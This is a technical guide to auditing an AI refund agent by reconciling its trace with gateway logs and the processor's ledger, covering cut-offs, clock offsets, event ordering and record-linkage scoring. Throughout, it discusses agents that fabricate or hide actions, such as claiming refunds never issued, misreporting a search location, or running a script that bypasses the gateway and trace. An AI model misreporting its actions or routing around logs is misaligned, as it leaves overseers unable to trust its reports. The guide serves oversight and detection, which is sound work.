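To adapt this routine to its refund agent, the shop first defines the period and the population, meaning the set of actions to reconcile. "All refunds on the shop's processor account on Tuesday" works well because the shop can draw up the list from either side. Defining the population as "all refunds in the agent's trace" would leave out any refund that the agent issued without recording it. The shop should give the agent its own credentials or account separately for refunds that staff issue by hand. The list should also include failed and refused calls, because an error in the trace doesn't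 prove that nothing happened.

The shop also has to decide what counts as one item. A logical action is one intended action, such as refunding the teapot, and each request sent to carry it out is an attempt. If the agent sends the request twice, the shop should record one logical action with two attempts, then check whether the processor issued one refund or two.

The shop should set the cut-off by one named clock, for instance midnight by the processor's creation time. A request that leaves the agent two seconds before midnight on Tuesday may reach the processor after midnight, so the shop lists it under Tuesday's open items and looks for it in Wednesday's ledger. The shop should also wait before exporting the records, because an export at one minute past midnight will produce many exceptions that would have cleared by morning.

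The next step is to match entries across the two records. Shared identifiers are the best evidence of a match, followed by the original charge and the amount. Refund amounts in the same currency need no tolerance, and a generous one could hide errors. With a tolerance of $50 per item, the agent's refund of 40 cents instead of $40 would count as a match. Times need some tolerance because records of the same refund can carry slightly different times.

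An unmatched entry may just be a timing difference, but the shop should only call it one if it can say which record is behind and when the matching entry should appear there. If the entry is still unmatched by then, the shop should investigate it. Without such a date, "probably timing" could become a permanent explanation, just as a careless bookkeeper can leave a cheque on the list of outstanding payments for years.

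An action has an unknown outcome when its reply is lost or late and the sender cannot tell whether it took effect. These actions belong on a suspense list, with the call's identifier, the amount, the original charge and the evidence that would settle the question. Each needs a named owner and a deadline. For the refund that timed out after thirty seconds, the owner might be someone in finance who must query the processor by noon the next day. Until the outcome is known, the agent should not tell the customer that the refund succeeded or failed, and it should not send a new request that could pay the customer twice.

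A suspense account makes the books balance by taking in the unexplained $12, but a suspense list does not, so the unknown refunds stay visibly open. The shop can sort them by age and pass overdue ones to someone senior. Neither Synapse nor Evolve could enforce a deadline on the other for resolving their exception, so a shop should agree with its processor beforehand on how to raise a disputed entry and when to expect a reply.

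A correction may change the records or the world outside them. The bakery records a bank fee by adding a dated entry, without altering earlier ones. The shop should likewise add a note to the action history and leave the original trace intact, since the mistake in it may be evidence. If a customer received 40 cents instead of $40, the shop also has to send the remaining $39.60.

AccountingCoach's rule, which is to add an item to the record that lacks it, assumes that the item is real. A refund that the agent issued but didn't report belongs in the corrected action history. But if the agent claimed a refund that never took place, adding it to the processor's side would make a fabricated action look like a timing difference. The shop should mark the claim as false, tell the customer and issue the refund if it is due.

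Finally, someone signs off on the reconciliation. The signed record should state the population, the period, the cut-off, the number of matched items and every open exception. The process also needs a way to reopen the period, as Evolve's growing total shows, because a refund that matched on Wednesday can still fail weeks later.

How often to reconcile depends on how fast mistakes do damage and how long the records last. The operator can compare the final report with the trace after every run. Refunds and other payments justify a daily comparison with the processor's ledger, plus later checks on any refund whose status could still change. For low-risk actions, once a week may be enough. The bakery's monthly schedule would be too slow for a shop whose gateway deletes log entries after seven days, because three weeks of entries would be gone before anyone looked.

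The agent should not reconcile its own actions, just as a bookkeeper who writes cheques should not prepare the bank reconciliation. A second agent is no better if it uses the same credentials or can edit the same trace. The team that built the agent is also a poor choice if its results depend on the agent's success rate. A language model can propose matches if a person checks a sample by hand. Whoever or whatever does the matching should have read-only access to the records.

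### Where there is no balance to check

The routine is weaker for actions that don't move money. Suppose an agent writes a script that contacts the processor directly and issues a $40 refund, bypassing both the trace and the gateway log. The two logs still agree, but the shop's balance at the processor is $40 lower than the balance in its books. If the script instead sends an email through an outside mail service, no balance changes, and comparing the two logs doesn't reveal the email.

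Accountants have other completeness checks that partly replace a balance. The simplest is to compare counts. If the trace has 31 refund calls and the gateway log has 30, at least one entry is missing. But the counts still agree if each record is missing a different entry, or if both are missing the same one.

Sequence numbers can show which log entries are missing. If a gateway numbers every call that passes through it, a jump from 118 to 120 shows that entry 119 is missing. Entries missing from the end of the log leave no gap, so the operator also needs an independent record of the last number issued. Sequence numbers can't reveal calls that bypass the gateway, because those calls never receive one.

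A hash total adds up a field whose sum is otherwise meaningless, such as order numbers. It doesn't require a cryptographic hash. If the trace lists refunds for orders 1041, 1057 and 1063, the total is 3161. If the gateway log's total is 2104, the difference is 1057, which suggests that the log is missing the entry for order 1057. Two errors can cancel each other out here too, and comparing totals can't detect a refund that is missing from both records.

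For some actions, the operator can create something closer to a balance by counting what exists before and after the agent runs. The number of files in a folder at the start, plus those created and minus those deleted, should equal the number at the end. An unrecorded deletion would make the totals disagree, but an unrecorded edit would not. Someone has to count the files beforehand, and the calculation has to include other people's changes to the folder.

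The analogy also depends on the other side supplying a record. Banks routinely send customers statements, which customers may have a duty to check, and auditors can ask a bank directly to confirm a balance. Many services that agents use send no regular statement of an account's activity. The operator has to export the data or query the service, and may find only the current state, such as a calendar without its deleted events. The operator should find out what records each service keeps, and for how long, before letting an agent act there.

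Bookkeepers can also compare a $40 exception with a $4,000 one, but an unmatched email and an unmatched file deletion have no common scale. The operator has to decide how serious an exception would be for each kind of action. An overall figure such as "99% matched" could hide the only deletion that mattered.

| Action | What the service may have recorded | Total that could reveal an omission |
|---|---|---|
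| Issuing a refund | Amount, charge, time and status | Balance of the shop's account |
| Sending an email | A copy in the sent folder | Number of messages in the folder, if nobody has deleted any |
| Editing a file | A new version, if the service keeps versions | None, since the number of files stays the same |
| Reading a customer's record | An entry in an access log, if the service keeps one | None |

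Reads are the hardest actions to reconcile because they don't change the data. They can still matter a great deal, for example if the refund agent opened the records of customers who had never contacted the shop. Neither the processor's ledger nor the customer database would show this. To check what an agent has read, the operator needs a data access log that was turned on before the agent started.

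## Putting events from different clocks in order

The trace and the gateway log usually show different times for the same refund call. The times may differ by a few milliseconds or by several hours. This can make a reply seem to arrive before the gateway sent it, or an approval seem to come before an action when it came after.

### Why one call has several times

Each computer has its own clock. The difference between two clocks at a given moment is their offset, and the gradual change in that offset is drift. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains about 1.7 seconds a day. Most computers regularly correct their clocks against a time server. A correction can set a clock back, so a later event may get an earlier timestamp in the same log.

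The recorded times would differ even if the clocks agreed, because the framework records when it sends a call and the gateway records when the call arrives, after a network delay. Some gateways write their entry only when the call ends. If an order lookup takes three seconds, and a refund starts one second into the lookup and takes half a second, such a gateway will list the refund first.

Many programs also collect log entries in memory and write them to disk in batches. If the program timestamps entries only when it writes the batch, calls made seconds apart can show the same time. Timestamps rounded to whole seconds also can't show which of two calls within the same second came first. Time zone differences cause much larger gaps. Local time is also ambiguous when clocks go back in autumn, because one hour occurs twice.

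The times that the model itself writes are the least reliable. A language model has no clock, so if its final report gives 10:15 as the time of a refund, the model either copied that time from its input or made it up. The same applies to times the model writes in a tool's arguments or a notes file, even if the surrounding software stores the text accurately.

Comparing many matched calls can help identify why their timestamps differ between two logs. A constant gap suggests a clock offset, or a time-zone error if it is a whole number of hours. A gap that grows steadily suggests clock drift. If the gap is longer for slow calls, one log probably records the start of each call and the other the end.

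### Estimating the offset from a request and its reply

A request and its reply can provide four times, two from each clock. In this example, all times are in milliseconds:

| Time | Event | Clock | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | Framework sends the request | Framework | 0 |
| t1 | Gateway receives the request | Gateway | 420 |
| t2 | Gateway sends the reply | Gateway | 920 |
| t3 | Framework receives the reply | Framework | 600 |

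Taken at face value, the framework received the reply 320 milliseconds before the gateway sent it. The Network Time Protocol, which computers use to set their clocks over the internet, resolves this with two formulas:

offset = ((t1 − t0) + (t2 − t3)) ÷ 2 = (420 + 320) ÷ 2 = 370

delay = (t3 − t0) − (t2 − t1) = 600 − 500 = 100

The framework waited 600 milliseconds, and the gateway held the request for 500 of those, so the request and reply together spent 100 milliseconds travelling. The gateway's clock is about 370 milliseconds ahead of the framework's.

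The 420 milliseconds between t0 and t1 are the offset plus the request's travel time. Travel time can't be negative, so the offset is at most 420. The 320 milliseconds between t3 and t2 are the offset minus the reply's travel time, so the offset is at least 320. The formula takes the midpoint, which is exact only if both messages took the same time. The error is at most half the delay, or 50 milliseconds here. The calculation doesn't show which clock is wrong.

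More exchanges can narrow the range, because the true offset must lie within every range they give. A second exchange shortly afterwards might narrow it to between 350 and 380. Exchanges with short delays are the most useful. Averaging many estimates won't remove the error if requests are consistently slower than replies. Estimates also go out of date, because two clocks that drift apart at 20 parts per million move another 72 milliseconds apart every hour.

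The limits still hold if a program records a message slightly before sending it or slightly after receiving it, because both only make the delay look longer. They can fail if the program records the sending time after the message has left, which might happen if it writes records in batches.

Many logs have only one time per call. Suppose the gateway recorded one event, at 700 on its own clock, sometime between receiving the request and replying. On the framework's clock, that event happened between 0 and 600, so the offset is between 100 and 700. The shop can apply the same reasoning to a refund's creation time in the processor's ledger. Stripe gives this time in whole seconds, which adds as much as one second of uncertainty.

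### Ordering events without clocks

In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a "happened-before" relation that orders many events without using clocks. It has three rules:

- If one program does A and then B, A happened before B.
- The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
- If A happened before B, and B happened before C, then A happened before C.

For the teapot refund, these rules put the framework's call before the refund server's request to the processor, and that request before the ledger entry. If a reply confirms the refund, the ledger entry also came before the reply. A result in the trace that contains the processor's identifier for the refund must be later than the refund, because the processor created the two together. This order holds no matter how inaccurate the clocks are.

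Lamport called two events concurrent when the rules give no order for them. No chain of messages leads from one to the other, though they may have happened at different times. For example, if the framework stops waiting after thirty seconds and the processor issues the refund at about that time, no message shows which came first.

Sequence numbers give the order of entries within one log, even if someone set its clock back. The operator needs to know when the program assigns them, because a gateway that numbers calls as they finish may not show the order in which they started. Numbers from two logs can't be compared. In Lamport's solution, each program keeps a counter, increases it at every event and sends its value with each message. The receiver raises its own counter above the value it received. If A happened before B, A has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that A happened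 before B.

### An approval that may have come too late

Suppose the shop requires a fraud-checking program to approve refunds over $100. The framework should wait for the approval before calling the refund tool, but the shop suspects that a bug makes it request the approval and the refund at the same time. The approval and the refund call would be a fraction of a second apart in either case, so a small clock error could reverse their recorded order.

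The fraud checker logs its approval at 10:15:04.510, and the refund server logs the refund call at 10:15:04.930. The approval seems to have come first by 420 milliseconds. But the fraud checker runs on the same computer as the framework, whose clock is about 370 milliseconds behind the gateway's, and the refund server's clock is about 30 milliseconds ahead of the gateway's. The shop converts both times to the gateway's clock:

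| Event | Logged time | Time on the gateway's clock | Margin of error | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 10:15:04.510 | 10:15:04.880 | ± 50 ms | 04.830 to 04.930 |
| Refund call | 10:15:04.930 | 10:15:04.900 | ± 40 ms | 04.860 to 04.940 |

These ranges, called uncertainty intervals, overlap, so either event could have come first. Timestamps alone can order two events only if the gap between them is larger than the two margins combined. Here the margins add up to 90 milliseconds, and the corrected gap is 20 milliseconds. The trace may list the approval's arrival before the refund call, but that doesn't settle the order, because the trace is the record the shop is trying to check.

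The shop can avoid the problem by having the fraud checker issue an unpredictable one-time code when it approves a refund, and having the refund server reject any call without a valid code. A call that contains the code must have come after the approval, whatever the clocks show. An identifier that the fraud checker assigns when the framework requests approval would not prove this, because it exists before the decision.

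The order of events also matters when a person approves an action. In an invented case from tianpan.co, a regulator asks whether a user authorised a transaction. The agent's trace and the chat log are several hundred milliseconds apart, and engineers have to match the records by user and approximate time. If they are off by one message, they could attach the user's "yes" to the wrong question.

### Clock limits in securities trading

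Securities regulators enforce limits on clock error. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574* (2017), known as RTS 25, set these limits until Regulation 2025/1155 replaced it on 2 March 2026. The European Commission adopted RTS 25 so that authorities could reconstruct everything that happens to an order, in accurate sequence and across trading venues. In the US, exchanges and broker-dealers report orders to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central database for regulators.

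The US limits below are from the CAT NMS Plan's *Standards for Self Reporting Deviations of Clock Synchronization Standards to FINRA CAT* (2020), last updated in March 2025. The EU limits are from the European Commission's (2025) published text of the new regulation.

| Rules | Clocks | Largest difference from the reference time |
|---|---|---|
| US | Exchanges | 100 microseconds |
| US | Broker-dealers | 50 milliseconds |
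| US | Either, for orders that people handle manually | 1 second |
| EU | Trading venues that process an order within 1 millisecond | 100 microseconds |
| EU | Slower trading venues | 1 millisecond |
| EU | Firms using high-frequency algorithms | 100 microseconds |
| EU | Voice trading, negotiated trades and manual quotes | 1 second |

A microsecond is a thousandth of a millisecond. The US reference is the atomic clock of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, while the EU uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international time standard.

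In *Regulatory Notice 16-23* (2016), the US brokerage regulator, FINRA, announced that it was tightening the limit on computer clock error from one second to 50 milliseconds. Under FINRA's *6820. Clock Synchronization* (2017), the limit covers drift and the time signal's transmission delay as well as the difference between the clocks. Firms must synchronise their clocks before the market opens, check them during the day and keep a log of the results for five years.

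A broker-dealer must report a clock that is 100 milliseconds off even once, or one that exceeds the 50-millisecond limit ten times within 24 hours. An exchange must report a clock that is one second outside its limit. The CAT NMS Plan requires the report by 8 a.m. on the third trading day afterwards, and it must state how often the firm synchronises and monitors its clocks.

The US rules could change. In April, the US securities regulator, the SEC (2026), asked for public comments as part of a full review of the audit trail. It had approved seven sets of cost-saving changes a month earlier, but none of them changed the clock limits.

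The EU's new limits are mostly the same as the old ones, but the fastest venues and firms now have to record times to a tenth of a microsecond instead of one microsecond. The new table for trading firms also leaves out the row that set a one-millisecond limit for all other trading activity. The rule most relevant to agents, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025), requires venues and firms to identify the exact point at which their systems apply a timestamp and to show that this point stays the same. Without that information, an investigator can't tell whether a time refers to the start of a call or its end, even if the clock is accurate.

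Even when clocks meet these limits, their timestamps can't always show which event came first. Two broker-dealers' clocks could be 100 milliseconds apart if one is 50 milliseconds fast and the other 50 milliseconds slow. Besides timestamps, CAT uses a "daisy chain" of order identifiers to link the events in an order's life, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026).

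### Choosing a clock and a matching window

An agent whose calls take hundreds of milliseconds doesn't need a clock accurate to a microsecond. Its operator can still adopt the other parts of these rules: a stated limit on clock error, a log of clock checks and a fixed point at which each program records the time.

The shop uses the processor's clock for the daily cut-off. To order events within a run, it needs more precise times from a clock the agent can't change. The gateway's clock is a good choice because the gateway exchanges messages with both the framework and the refund server, so the shop can estimate how far each of their clocks is from the gateway's. The shop should synchronise the gateway to UTC and store every corrected time in a separate field, leaving the original unchanged.

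The matching window is the range of times in which the shop looks for the corresponding entry in another log. Suppose the offset estimate has a margin of 50 milliseconds and calls take up to 200 milliseconds to reach the gateway. After the shop corrects for the offset, the gateway's entry should fall between 50 milliseconds before and 250 milliseconds after the framework's. The window is uneven because a call cannot arrive before the framework sends it. If the gateway logs only the end of a call, the window must also allow for the longest time a call can take. Timestamps in whole seconds can widen it by up to another second.

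A window that is too narrow turns ordinary delays into exceptions, while one that is too wide can match the wrong calls. If the agent sends two $40 refunds 100 milliseconds apart, both gateway entries could fall within the window for either call, so the shop should compare several other fields as well as time. The shop can test its window on calls it has already matched by a shared identifier, but this sample may leave out the slowest calls because they are more likely to time out without a complete record.

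For each time it relies on, the shop should record:

- the original value, with its time zone and precision
- the program that wrote it and the clock it used
- the event it marks, such as sending, arrival or completion
- the estimated offset, its margin of error and when the shop measured it

A timeline of the run should also show whether the order of two events was established by a message between them or by times that don't overlap. If neither establishes it, the shop should mark the order as unknown. Otherwise, software that sorts by corrected time would list the approval 20 milliseconds before the refund, and a later reader could mistake that for proof that the agent had waited.

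## Matching trace entries to gateway, proxy and service logs

Even after correcting the clocks, the shop may find several gateway entries within the time window for one trace entry. To choose among them, it converts both logs to the same format, pairs entries that share an identifier, and scores the rest by how well their other fields match.

Paired entries can disagree. Vispute and Kadam mention an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its tool call had sent "Ashburn". Both entries belong to one call, and an investigator needs to see the difference between them. A program that paired only entries with equal arguments would instead list a fabricated search of Montreal and an unreported search of Ashburn.

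### Converting both logs to the same form

Suppose the trace stores the arguments of a refund call as `{"order": 1041, "amount": 4000}` and the gateway stores them as `{"amount":4000,"order":1041}`. These arguments are identical because field order and spacing don't matter in JSON, the text format of MCP messages. Their hashes differ, however, because the text differs. Before hashing, the shop's program should sort the field names, remove the extra spaces and write all numbers in the same way. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme is a published set of rules for this. The program must keep list items in their original order, which can matter.

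OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names, specifies structured data for arguments but allows a framework to store them as one long string. The program has to unpack that string before hashing the arguments, since its extra quotation marks would also change the hash.

Tool names can differ too. A gateway in front of several servers may add a prefix, so that "issue_refund" in the trace becomes "payments_issue_refund" in the gateway log. Field names can also vary within one company, because OpenTelemetry tells developers of older tracing software to keep its existing field names by default. TrueFoundry, which sells gateway software, says the newer conventions are still in development. The shop therefore needs a conversion table for each version it runs.

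The units in the table should come from each tool's documentation, never from a guess based on the size of a number. A rule that treated small amounts as dollars would turn the 40-cent refund into 4000 cents and hide the mistake. The shop should also store converted values next to the originals so that conversion mistakes stay visible.

Identities need a separate table that records which agent held which credential, and when, because the trace names the agent, the gateway may log only a credential, and the ledger shows the shop's account. MCP clients normally also send their name and version with each request, but the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) says the protocol doesn't verify this information and advises developers not to rely on it for security decisions.

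### Identifiers and how far each one travels

A single refund can have six identifiers, and few of them appear in more than one organisation's records.

| Identifier | Assigned by | In the trace | In the gateway log | In the processor's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call ID | Model provider or framework | Yes | If the framework adds it to the request | If the refund server adds it to the refund's notes |
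| MCP request ID | MCP client | If the framework records it | If the operator configures it | No |
| Trace context | Framework | Yes | If the framework sends it | No |
| Gateway's request ID | Gateway | If the gateway returns it and the framework records it | Yes | No |
| Idempotency key | Refund server or framework | If the framework creates it | If it is one of the tool's arguments | With the request |
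| Refund ID | Processor | If the tool returns it and the framework records results | If the gateway records replies | Yes |

The tool call ID links a model's tool call to the result the framework returns. MCP doesn't reserve a field for it, but a developer can add it to a request's metadata.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) request ID is not unique across a log. The protocol only requires it to differ from the sender's other unanswered requests, so a client can reuse an ID once it has a reply, and two clients can use the same ID at the same time. Until July 2026, MCP servers could also assign a session ID, which narrowed the search. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the session ID's removal. OpenTelemetry still has a field for it, but the field may be empty for organizations that have moved to the new version. They would then have to combine the request ID with the client's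 credential and the time.

Trace context is a better link between the framework and the gateway. It is a line of text that a program sends with a request so that the next program can connect its records to the sender's. It contains a 32-digit number for the whole run and a 16-digit number for the operation that sent the request. Every call in the run shares the longer number, so the shop needs the shorter one to identify a single call. A gateway that takes part in tracing replaces the shorter number with its own before forwarding the request, so the shop has to use the gateway's entry to match the trace to the refund server's log. MCP reserves a place for trace context but doesn't require it. Some frameworks add it to outgoing tool calls, including Strands Agents (*strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*).

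An idempotency key is an identifier that a program sends with a request so that the service carries out the request at most once, even if it arrives several times. The program reuses the key when it repeats the request, so attempts with the same key belong to one logical action. The key can't be used to distinguish those attempts from each other.

None of these identifiers reaches an outside service unless somebody arranges it. In tianpan.co's invented example, an agent emails a quarterly report, and the email provider gives the message a new ID that has no link to the agent's records. The post recommends creating one transaction ID when the user makes the request and writing it into every log. This works for software the company controls, but the email provider may have nowhere to store the ID.

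Recording the service's own ID in the trace avoids that problem, because the service has already created it. The refund server only has to include the refund ID in its result, and the operator has to turn on result recording. The shop can then look up the refund in the ledger and compare its amount, charge and status with the trace. The shop should take the ID from the tool's result, not from the final report, where the model could have made it up. If the reply never arrived, the trace won't contain a refund ID. To prepare for this, the shop can have the refund server put the tool call ID in the refund's notes, then search the ledger for that ID.

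### Scoring pairs without a shared identifier

Statisticians faced the same problem when they combined files about people and the files shared no identification number. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) sets out a method for deciding whether two records describe the same person, object or event. The method gives each field a weight based on two probabilities: m, the chance that the field agrees when the records belong together, and u, the chance that it agrees when they don't.

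weight if the field agrees = log2(m ÷ u)

weight if the field disagrees = log2((1 − m) ÷ (1 − u))

Suppose the shop is matching an hour of calls. Its gateway logs only the end of each call, and some calls are slow, so the shop uses a three-minute window.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the arguments | 0.98 | 0.001 | +9.94 | −5.64 |
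| Time within the window | 0.95 | 0.05 | +4.25 | −4.25 |
| Tool name | 0.99 | 0.25 | +1.99 | −6.23 |

The value is 0.05 because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour. If an agent used four tools equally often, u for the tool name would be 0.25. If all three fields agree, the total is about 16.2, so this combination is about 74,000 times as likely for a true pair as for a false one.

Most possible pairs are false, however. If each log has 1,000 entries and every entry has one partner, only 1,000 of the million possible pairs are true. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's record-linkage software, Splink, accounts for this by adding log2(λ ÷ (1 − λ)) to the total, where λ is the share of all pairs that are true. Here λ is 0.001, so the added term is about −10. The total falls to 6.2, giving a 98.7% probability that the pair is true. With only 100 entries in each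 log, the same three agreements would give 99.9%.

The shop then sets two cut-offs. It accepts pairs whose total is above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and has a person review those in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen rates of false and missed matches, their rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided. If the shop wants 99% certainty for refunds, it needs a total of about 7, so the pair in the example would go to a reviewer.

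Agreement on a rare value should add more weight than agreement on a common one, as Fellegi and Sunter illustrate with surnames. If 200 of the gateway's 1,000 entries have the same argument hash, u for that hash is 0.2 and agreement on it adds only 2.3. A value missing from either record adds nothing, so a redacted field should count neither for nor against a pair.

A hash can also be too strict. If one argument differs, as in the Montreal search, the hash contributes −5.64 and the pair would almost certainly be rejected, so the shop should compare any leftover entries argument by argument.

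To estimate m, the shop can take pairs it has already matched by identifier and count how often each of the other fields agrees. To estimate u, it can do the same count on unrelated entries paired at random. The estimates remain useful as long as the programs that write the logs don't change. After an update that alters how the framework writes arguments, the old value of 0.98 could be badly wrong.

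Comparing every pair of entries also becomes slow as the logs grow, so statisticians divide the files into blocks and compare entries only within each block. The shop could use one block per hour, with a few minutes of overlap to avoid missing a call that starts at 9:59 and ends at 10:01.

### Why identical calls need counting

Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent, meaning that among false pairs, agreement on one field doesn't make agreement on another more likely. The example breaks this rule slightly. Two calls with the same order number and amount are probably both refund calls, so the matching tool name adds almost no evidence. Leaving out the tool name lowers the probability from 98.7% to about 95%.

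The rule fails when an agent repeats the same call. Suppose the agent checks the status of the same refund five times within a minute. The five trace entries and five gateway entries form 25 possible pairs, and all 25 agree on arguments, time and tool. The formula gives each pair a 98.7% probability of being a true match, but only five pairs are true matches, so the correct probability is 20%.

The shop should match such calls as a group, by count. If each log has five entries, the match is complete, even though nobody can tell which entries correspond. If the gateway log has only four, one call is missing from it, and the shop may not be able to tell which. Pairing the entries in time order would add no evidence about which ones correspond.

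Counting also keeps a program from missing a duplicate refund, which is a more expensive mistake. If the trace has one $40 refund and the ledger has two against the same charge, both ledger entries match the trace entry perfectly, and a program that accepts both matches would miss the second refund. Outside the groups described below, the program should use each entry only once and report whatever is left over.

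### One action with several entries

Some calls legitimately produce more entries in one log than in the other, and the most familiar cause is a retry. According to Model Context Protocol, a client using the July version of MCP that loses the connection while waiting for a reply must resend the request under a new request ID. The gateway log then shows two IDs for one logical action.

The same version also produces repeated requests when nothing has gone wrong. If a refund server needs the user's confirmation, it replies asking for more input, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. A shop that counted refund calls at the gateway would count one refund as two. It can avoid this by reading the result type, which is "input_required" in the first reply and "complete" in the second. A server can also put its own identifier in the first reply, which the client returns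 with the second request.

For slow jobs, an MCP server can return a handle (an identifier for the job), which the client uses to check whether the job is done. One tool call may then produce dozens of status requests, all with the same handle. Clients can also send a request just to check which version of MCP a server supports. The Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* warns that these requests change what appears in raw logs. The team reconciling the logs should label them by method and keep them out of the list of possible unreported actions.

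A single call may also cause several requests beyond the gateway. The refund server might look up the charge, issue the refund and attach a note. The shop can list the requests it expects from each tool, so that a second refund request stands out but the lookup doesn't. For a batch, such as one call that refunds 30 customers, the shop should compare the number of refunds and their total in the trace and the logs, then each customer's amount.

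Several trace entries can also correspond to one request. The framework and its MCP library may each record the same tool call, or a program may combine five edits to a file into one save. The shop should group these entries by a shared identifier or a rule it set beforehand, rather than let the matching program search for any group that adds up to the right amount. Twenty small refunds can form more than a million combinations, and one may well add up to $120 by coincidence.

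### Entries that one log never had

No matching program can correctly pair an entry with one that nobody recorded or that belongs to a different agent. If two agents share a credential, the gateway and processor logs may not show which agent issued a refund. Comparing the ledger with one agent's trace would then make all the other agent's refunds look unreported. The shop could combine both traces before matching, but then a refund that one agent failed to record could match a refund that the other falsely claimed. Giving each agent its own credential is better. The network connection can't reliably identify the agent, because the current MCP rules allow unrelated requests to share a connection.

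Sampling causes more confusing gaps. Suppose the framework and the gateway independently keep a random 10% of the same 1,000 calls. Each log has about 100 entries, but only about ten calls appear in both. Around 90 trace entries would look fabricated and 90 gateway entries unreported, although the agent did nothing wrong. The shop should keep every tool call, or at least have both programs sample by the same run number so that they keep the same runs.

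Trace context ends with a flag that shows whether the sender may have recorded the operation. If a gateway entry has no counterpart in the trace and the flag is off, sampling is the likely reason. Since the flag comes from the agent's side, the shop shouldn't accept an off flag as an explanation for an unmatched refund.

Redaction removes the fields most useful for matching, such as a customer's email address. The programs that write the trace and the outside log can both replace the address with a keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key they share. Equal addresses then still match, and someone without the key can't test guesses. An ordinary hash gives an order number little protection, because a computer can quickly try every possible number. Programs should calculate hashes before they shorten long arguments, since shortened text has a different hash.

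Some calls never pass through the gateway. A framework may run its file-editing tools itself and start some MCP servers on the same computer, where a network gateway can't record the calls. The shop should note which route each tool normally takes, so it knows when to expect a gateway entry. Vispute and Kadam cover local MCP servers by wrapping each one in a small program that logs every message and looks to the agent exactly like the real server. The shop should also compare the trace directly with the ledger to find refunds that are missing from both the trace and the gateway log.

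### Measuring the matching program's errors

A matching program can make a false match, by pairing entries from different calls, or miss a match, by failing to pair entries from the same call. To measure both kinds of error, people need to check a sample by hand without seeing the program's decisions. Choosing pairs at random doesn't work, because 200 pairs out of a million possible ones would probably include no true pairs.

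Instead, the shop can check 200 of the pairs the program accepted. If four are wrong, the false-match rate is about 2%. To estimate missed matches, the shop can take 200 random trace entries that people have matched to entries in the gateway log. If the program failed to match ten of those pairs, it misses about 5%.

In a day with 1,000 calls, a 5% rate means about 50 missed pairs, each of which leaves an unmatched entry in both logs. At ten minutes per entry, staff would spend almost 17 hours on 100 false exceptions. The roughly 20 false matches are more dangerous because they create no extra work and so go unchecked. If the program pairs an unreported refund with the trace entry for another call, the refund never appears on the list of exceptions. The shop should therefore set a high cut-off for refunds and other payments, but can accept a lower one for order lookups.

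These error rates also affect any score the shop calculates from the matches. Vispute and Kadam's program gives each run a fidelity score between 0 and 1, based partly on its rates of fabricated and hidden calls. If the matching program misses 5% of true pairs, a completely honest agent would appear to have fabricated about 5% of its calls and hidden about 5%.

If all 200 checked pairs are correct, the false-match rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Real fabrications may be too rare to appear in a sample of 200. The shop can test whether the program would catch them by copying the logs, deleting some gateway entries and changing some amounts in the copy, and counting how many of the changes the program finds.

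People also make errors when they match records by hand. *Record Linkage*, a set of slides on the website of Eustat, the Basque statistics office, describes a large matching project done entirely by clerks, which took 3,000 of them six months and had a false-match rate of 5%. In a 1990 project, a computer made 75% of the matches, 200 clerks finished the work in six weeks, and the rate was 0.2%. The shop should have two people check the same sample separately and review every pair on which they disagree. Replacing either person with a language model is risky, because such models have accepted too many of agents' claims in some tests.

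## How retries, timeouts and caching make records disagree

Entries can fail to match even when both logs are complete and the matching program makes no mistakes. Replies get lost, software resends requests without notifying the model, and a cache answers some calls before they reach the service. The resulting mismatches look much like those left by an agent that invented or hid an action, so reviewers have to rule out these causes before blaming the agent.

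### Three outcomes behind one timeout

Suppose the customer with the cracked teapot paid $100 for an order that also included a pan. The agent calls the refund tool for $40, and the trace records a timeout. There are three possibilities:

- The request never reached the processor, so there is no refund.
- The processor issued the refund, but its reply got lost.
- The request is still on its way, perhaps in a queue, and the processor will issue the refund after the framework has stopped waiting. This is a late commit.

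The trace looks the same in all three cases, so the refund has an unknown outcome and belongs on the suspense list. The gateway log shows the outcome only if it contains the refund server's reply. A refund entry in the ledger proves that the refund went through, but a missing entry could mean either that the request was lost or that the refund hasn't committed yet.

A second request does no harm if the action is idempotent, meaning that carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Refunding the whole $100 is idempotent in practice, because the processor would reject a second full refund. A $40 refund could go through twice, since the charge is large enough to cover both, and a repeated request to send an email could send a second copy.

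Some error messages, like no response at all, leave it unclear whether an operation took effect. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* says developers should treat the outcome as unknown when a request returns code 500, a general server error. Stripe also tries to resolve failed operations while recovering from an incident, so a refund can appear in the ledger well after the trace recorded an error. Other errors, such as an invalid API key or a rate limit, are clear because they stop the request before execution begins, so no money has moved.

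A reply that never reached the agent may still be recorded by software between the agent and the outside service. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on a working installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and deliberately withheld some replies. In some runs, the program that executed the agent's tools had received a newly created issue's number, but the agent never saw it. If the reply had not reached that program either, the program had no number to look up. For the teapot, the shop should therefore search the gateway log first, then the refund server's log, then the ledger.

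### Why checking first doesn't guarantee a single refund

As a precaution, the agent can look for the refund in the ledger and resend the request only if the refund isn't there. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that this can fail no matter how carefully the agent checks.

The first of Li's two propositions concerns a timed-out request for an action that isn't idempotent, at a service that accepts no idempotency key. Some policies are certain to complete the task within a time T if the request never executes. Any such policy is also certain to produce a duplicate if the request instead executes after a delay longer than T plus the lag of the service's records.

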